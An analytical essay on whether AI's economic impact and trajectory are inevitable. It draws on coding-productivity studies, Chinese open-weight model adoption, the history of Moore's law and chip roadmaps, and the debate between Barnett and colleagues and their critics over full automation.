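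So far, Narayanan and Kapoor look right about most organisations. But the surveys largely covered models from 2025 and earlier, and today's models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company could give some of that work to AI without redesigning every job around it. Unlike an electric motor, AI might also help with the redesign.

Their argument applies least to the AI companies themselves, which can use their latest model without waiting for a new product, a sales contract or a regulator. If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI was already speeding up research there while most firms saw no effect on their productivity. AI could therefore keep improving quickly even if the rest of the economy takes decades to adapt.

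### More code than finished software

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their work shows what happens when adoption is no longer the obstacle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise.

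This is impressive, but developers who have to double a number can do so by dividing their work into smaller pieces. A change that nobody reverses may still not have been worth making. Measuring what reaches users would be better.

The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

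Both figures could be true. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so a team can make 30% more releases. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. AI may speed those up too, but companies would have to trust it with decisions that people now make, much as factory owners had to give up their belts to get the full benefit of motors.

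The downloads suggest that people's limited time for new software also limits how widely it spreads. A team that finishes twice as many programs may not find twice as many users.

### Chinese models in American companies

Companies choosing an AI model also give national rivalry less weight than many politicians want. American start-ups and large firms are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, published on 20 November 2026. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said a year earlier that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

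These companies may still consider security. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending any data to China. The committee chairs are worried about risks to the country, such as hidden flaws or growing dependence on a rival, and an individual company bears little of that risk. But it pays the full extra cost of choosing a more expensive model, while its competitors might choose a cheaper one.

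The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. Ding's theory is more reassuring. If power comes mainly from using a general-purpose technology widely, American companies that adopt a good Chinese model may strengthen the American economy more than China's. That benefit depends on a continuing supply of models. A company can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but a Chinese developer could stop releasing new ones.

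The chairs also want more American open models, which would change the companies' incentives without requiring them to ignore costs. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If both costs cover the whole test, each successful task cost about an eighth as much with Ergo. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests, so American companies that can use either may still choose the Chinese model.

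## The belief that AI's course is already fixed

Companies and governments plan around what they expect AI to become, and their plans can help make those expectations come true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy to AI. In Merton's example, customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

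A forecast about technology can work in a similar way when several companies must invest before any of them can earn a return. Suppose a toolmaker could spend $100 million developing a machine for the next generation of chips. It would earn $300 million if chip makers were ready to use the machine on time, and nothing otherwise. The investment makes sense if the toolmaker thinks the chance that they will be ready is more than one in three. A forecast that raises the toolmaker's estimate from 20% to 50% therefore makes the investment worthwhile. Once chip makers hear that the machine is coming, they have more reason to get ready for it.

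### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the most economical number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that the number would reach 65,000 by 1975, which was about right. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, though journalists have often given the figure as 18 months. Over twenty years, a yearly doubling multiplies the number by about a million, a doubling every 18 months by about 10,000, and a doubling every two years by about 1,000.

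Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law looked so accurate partly because people kept revising it. Moore's 1975 graph also had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only chips near the limit of what manufacturers could make, and few from those years came close. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in popular articles in 1977 without this explanation, so readers saw what looked like nearly twenty years of unbroken progress.

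The pace became steadier after that. Mollick finds that a doubling about every 26 months fits memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. By then chip makers had settled on similar products and processes, and Japanese competition gave American companies a strong reason to keep up.

American companies also began to plan together. Their trade association sponsored a first technology roadmap in 1992, and in 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help write an international one. Kyu explains how the system worked in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. Each edition set targets for the next 15 years, or about five generations of chips. Committees of experts listed what each generation would need and how close engineers were to providing it. Companies mostly knew how to make the first two generations and paid for that work themselves. Universities and government laboratories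 helped test competing ideas for the next two. Nobody knew how to make the fifth, but researchers could see which problems they had to solve and by when.

The roadmap committees could not make anyone follow their targets. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why companies followed them anyway. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and the firms responsible for them can't fully see each other's plans, so they need a shared target. Even chief executives felt locked into Moore's law because they believed their suppliers and competitors were.

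Companies reached the roadmap's targets early rather than simply following its schedule. The 1994 edition set targets for circuit features of 0.18 micrometres in 2001, 0.13 in 2004 and 0.10 in 2007. According to Kyu, leading processors reached the first two sizes in 1999 and 2001, and went below the third in 2004. The comparison is rough because the targets were for memory chips, but companies evidently tried to beat the schedule. Moore recalled that once the industry recognised that a new generation came every three years, his company began to aim for two years to get ahead of its competitors.

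### How much physics explains

Carver Mead, the engineer who named Moore's law, said that it was "about human belief". Kevin Kelly quotes him in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* but argues that belief can't be the whole explanation, because some trends began before anyone noticed them, such as the exponential growth in magnetic disk capacity from 1956. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published the falling cost of reading DNA, reviewers said they knew of no evidence for the trend. Moore doubted that anyone in 1975 was planning a business around his law, so belief in it can hardly explain its first ten years.

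Chips improved much more than most products because of the physics of transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of k, they can fit k² times as many transistors into the same area. Each one switches k times as fast and uses 1/k² as much power, so the chip gets no hotter. Shrinking by a factor of about 1.4 therefore doubles the number of transistors and makes each one about 1.4 times as fast.

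Physical limits also ended part of the trend, the rise in clock speeds. By the mid-2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further without transistors leaking current, so faster chips overheated. Intel had predicted in 2000 that its processors would reach 10 gigahertz by 2011. It had strong reasons to make that happen, but in 2011 its processors still ran at less than four gigahertz.

Some engineers see Moore's law as one case of the learning curve, an argument that Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports. If costs follow Wright's law, C = C₁x⁻ᵇ, and total production x grows at a steady rate g, then

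C = C₁e^(−bgt)

so the cost falls by the same percentage every year, whether or not anyone has heard of Moore's law. But g depends on how many factories companies build, and they have to build them years before the sales they are hoping for. By 2015 a new factory cost about $14 billion. Expectations therefore still matter, because they affect how fast production grows.

The best evidence that belief mattered is that companies worked much harder over time to stay on schedule. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With constant effort, progress would have slowed. Growing sales paid for many of those researchers, but the steady pace is hard to explain unless managers were aiming for it. Companies can also choose a different pace. IBM increased the density of its hard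 disks by about 25% a year for decades, then set a target of 60% around 1990 because smaller competitors were catching up.

A scaling law can play a similar role in AI. Companies that trust it find it easier to raise money for a larger training run, and their competitors can see the same curve. But people keep trusting the curve only if the larger models do turn out better.

### Shared visions of AI

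A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared vision of a desirable future that people think science and technology can bring about, and that institutions adopt and promote in public. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the government as the regulator of a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to build the nation. An imaginary is broader than a forecast because it includes ideas about how people should live and who should be in charge.

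Fisher and Severini examine the assumptions behind such visions of AI, distinguishing people who consider it inevitable that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will transform society from those who consider it merely likely, and both from sceptics. Confident predictions of this kind are much older than computers. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added the social argument that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build it first.

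Fisher and Severini think that this makes the belief self-reinforcing. A government that is sure somebody will build AGI has a strong reason to be first, and other governments that notice its efforts have a reason to join in. They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The Manhattan Project, motivated by fear of a German bomb, is a partial precedent. But Fisher and Severini do not measure how much the belief adds to spending on AI. People may also believe AGI is coming because they have watched models improve, in which case that progress would explain both the belief and the investment.

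Expectations can also create opposition. Jedlička argues that expecting advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, and criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control without resisting. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have already proposed a ban on superintelligence, which is some evidence that expectations create opposition, since they would be unlikely to propose a ban if they thought nobody could build it.

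### What two executives' essays show

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and sounds prophetic, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Despite these differences, Barkett argues, both men distance themselves from hype before predicting enormous changes, present AGI as the next stage of human progress, and mention risks without changing their conclusions. Neither discusses his company's commercial interests, though each describes a future that seems to need companies like his. Altman sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who decided whether to fund it.

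The evidence that the essays present AGI as destiny is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. In the passage Barkett emphasises, Amodei says where humanity was already heading, but he is talking about democracy and the rule of law, and he adds "if not inevitably". Elsewhere in the essay, he says the basic development of AI seems inevitable unless the risks derail it. He gives this as a reason he concentrated on the risks, where he thought his actions could make more difference. Believing that AI development is inevitable can therefore lead people to be more careful.

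A close reading can establish what the executives wrote, what they left out and what their essays have in common, but not whether anybody believed them, as Barkett accepts, or whether they changed what anybody built. Microsoft had committed most of its $13 billion investment in OpenAI before either essay appeared. Two essays also can't show that the companies' position made their leaders write this way, because that would require a comparison with leaders in other positions. To measure the effect on investment, researchers could give investors the same facts about a company with either a confident or a cautious forecast, and compare how much each group commits.

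The motives for calling a future inevitable are a little easier to identify. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) complained that people who do so earn lecture fees and book contracts, while their audiences get the comfort of thinking that the future is already decided. AI companies also need investors and staff. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job, and Drago asks why a company would need to recruit people for something that is bound to happen. The obvious answer is that a company can be sure a market will exist and still want to reach it first.

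### Is there only one path?

Barnett and colleagues compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They argue that people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it, and can't control where it leads. They also argue that it leads to full automation, and that full automation is desirable.

Barnett and colleagues argue for a single technology tree because inventions have prerequisites, people often arrive at the same major inventions independently, and isolated societies have developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

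These similarities are good evidence that large settled societies tend to invent some of the same things, but not that they invent them in the same order. Barnett and colleagues mention that both peoples used zero. Europeans worked iron for about 2,000 years before they adopted zero, while Mesoamericans used zero for well over a thousand years and never smelted iron.

Drago emphasises the wheel, which Mesoamericans used on toys but not for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Maya had suitable roads, one of them over sixty miles long. He adds that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts. The best answer is that wheels may not have been worth the trouble. Llamas are small, Inca roads climbed mountains by steps, and the Aztecs could move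 heavy goods by canoe. The wheelbarrow was not an obvious next step either, since Europeans had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in the Middle Ages. If this is right, material conditions explain why the wheel went unused, but they also led different societies along different paths.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. But an octopus has no blind spot, because its nerve fibres run behind the retina, and insects have a completely different kind of eye. Kelly, who thinks that the general sequence of inventions is inevitable, allows for such differences. In The Technium's *Progression of the Inevitable*, he notes that historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. He concludes that the electric light bulb was inevitable, but that no particular design was.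 Barnett and colleagues need a stronger claim than Kelly's, because they predict what form AI will take.

### Can people refuse a decisive advantage?

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, but they deny that anyone can permanently prevent one that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Besides nuclear weapons, they cite printing presses, which Catholic monarchs failed to control; British industrial machinery, whose designs smugglers took abroad; and encryption software, which spread over the internet in the 1990s despite American restrictions.

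These are all cases of failing to stop a technology from spreading after it had been invented. Copying a program is easier than building the data centre needed to train a leading AI model. Some controls on spread have also lasted a long time. China kept the secret of making silk from reaching the Mediterranean until the sixth century, although anyone who learned it stood to make a fortune.

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Drago objects that their theory can explain any outcome, because they can decide whether a technology's advantage was decisive after seeing whether people built it. Barnett and colleagues could meet this objection by saying in advance how large and how quick an advantage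 has to be. The speed of cloning's payoff can be judged in advance, because a clone takes about twenty years to grow up. But they set no general threshold, so nobody can yet test the claim properly.

Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy, which he says now produces close to half of the world's electricity. That is roughly its share of generating capacity, but it produced about a third of the electricity in 2024. Barnett and colleagues could reply that solar power succeeded by becoming a cheap substitute, as they would expect, and that the world still burns about as much coal as ever. But governments deliberately helped to make solar power cheap. If substitutes make restraint possible and people can create them on purpose, people have more control over their course than a stream does.

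Other critics of the essay stress how much can depend on one person. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The best reply is that Petrov affected the use of an existing technology. We also don't know whether his superiors would have launched an attack if he had reported the warning as real. Most inventors are easier to replace than an officer with a few minutes to decide, because somebody else can make the same discovery later. Still, a nuclear war would have changed the course of technology for a very long time. Anyone who says that this course is fixed "regardless of what choices we make now" has to leave out such events.

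Humanity's ability to act together can also grow, even though states compete. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The strongest objection to this comparison is that those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and that governments would have to learn to cooperate on AI before companies finish building it. These are good reasons to doubt that governments will cooperate in time, but Barnett and colleagues give no argument that it is impossible.

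### Full automation

Barnett and colleagues think AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them, even though the second kind sells better for now. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same reasoning applies to almost every job.

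Even if machines replace people in most jobs, they will replace them in every job only if the machine always costs less than a person with good tools, and customers and lawmakers always accept it. Computers have played chess better than any human for about twenty years, yet people still prefer to watch humans play. Barnett and colleagues also argue that a country that rejects AI will fall far behind. This is plausible, but a country could adopt a great deal of AI and still keep people in some jobs. Barnett and colleagues could answer that those jobs would limit how fast the country's economy grew. The effect might be large if the jobs were in research or manufacturing, and small if they were in childcare or the courts.

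They argue that full automation is desirable because it would bring material abundance, cures that would greatly extend people's lives, and the chance to end chronic pain. Drago quotes Matthew Barnett, one of the three, who had estimated earlier in 2025 that there was a one in three chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what people need to survive, and a two in three chance within 100 years. The two views are compatible if people can live on something other than wages. Mechanize has argued that they could live on investments, charity and government support, and that today's taxes and welfare programmes show that the rich can't simply keep everything. Drago replies that in many oil states, whose governments don't depend on their citizens' work, rulers have kept most of the wealth. Drago and Mechanize therefore disagree mainly about whether ordinary people would keep their political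 power once nobody needed their labour, which is a separate question from whether automation is inevitable.

### If it will happen anyway

Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Drago thinks such arguments let people avoid blame for the harm they do. Barnett and colleagues don't explicitly use inevitability to excuse harm, since they defend acceleration as a good thing. But many people do reason that hastening a technology does no harm if it will arrive anyway, which doesn't follow even if the technology really is inevitable.

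Suppose somebody will certainly build a factory that makes a dangerous chemical. The risk to the town still depends on when the factory opens and who builds it. Each year it runs, there is a 2% chance of a leak that poisons the town, until an antidote becomes available in 2036. If the factory opens in 2035, the chance of a poisoning before then is 2%. If an investor gets it opened in 2030, the town faces six years of risk, and the chance is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If it opens after the antidote is available, the chance is zero. A more careful company with a yearly risk of 0.5% could open the factory in 2030 and keep the chance to about 3%.

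Hastening can also do good. If the chemical were a medicine that saved 100 lives a year, opening five years early would save 500 people, which might be worth the extra risk. Barnett and colleagues rely on this kind of benefit when they argue that faster automation would bring cures sooner. They therefore can't also treat the date as unimportant when somebody raises the harms of AI arriving earlier, such as people having less time to prepare.

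The order of events could affect how far automation goes. Drago argues that tools for assisting workers sell best while workers still have wages to spend. If companies automate a large share of jobs first, the market for those tools could shrink before they are good enough to compete.

The atomic bomb is a real example of a technology where it mattered who built it. In The Technium, Kelly describes research by Spencer Weart on a formula for working out when a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States found it independently during the Second World War. Only two of them used it in their experiments, and one of those two went on to build the bomb. The discovery of the formula was probably inevitable by then, but the war could have ended very differently if the German team had built the bomb instead.

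A company might still say that its work makes no difference because a competitor would do the same work just as soon. Sometimes this is true, as when OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic refused its terms. But a company that makes no difference can't take credit for the benefits either. Bringing a technology forward even slightly can have a large effect. About 170,000 people die every day, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, having it one day sooner would save 17,000 lives. Having one day less to find a dangerous flaw could also do great harm.

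Dafoe warns that people who make the opposite mistake, denying that structural forces limit their choices, can waste effort on plans that those forces make unworkable. For example, campaigners might persuade one AI company to stop work on its most advanced models, only for a less careful rival to take the lead. Campaigners who expected this would instead seek a rule covering every company.
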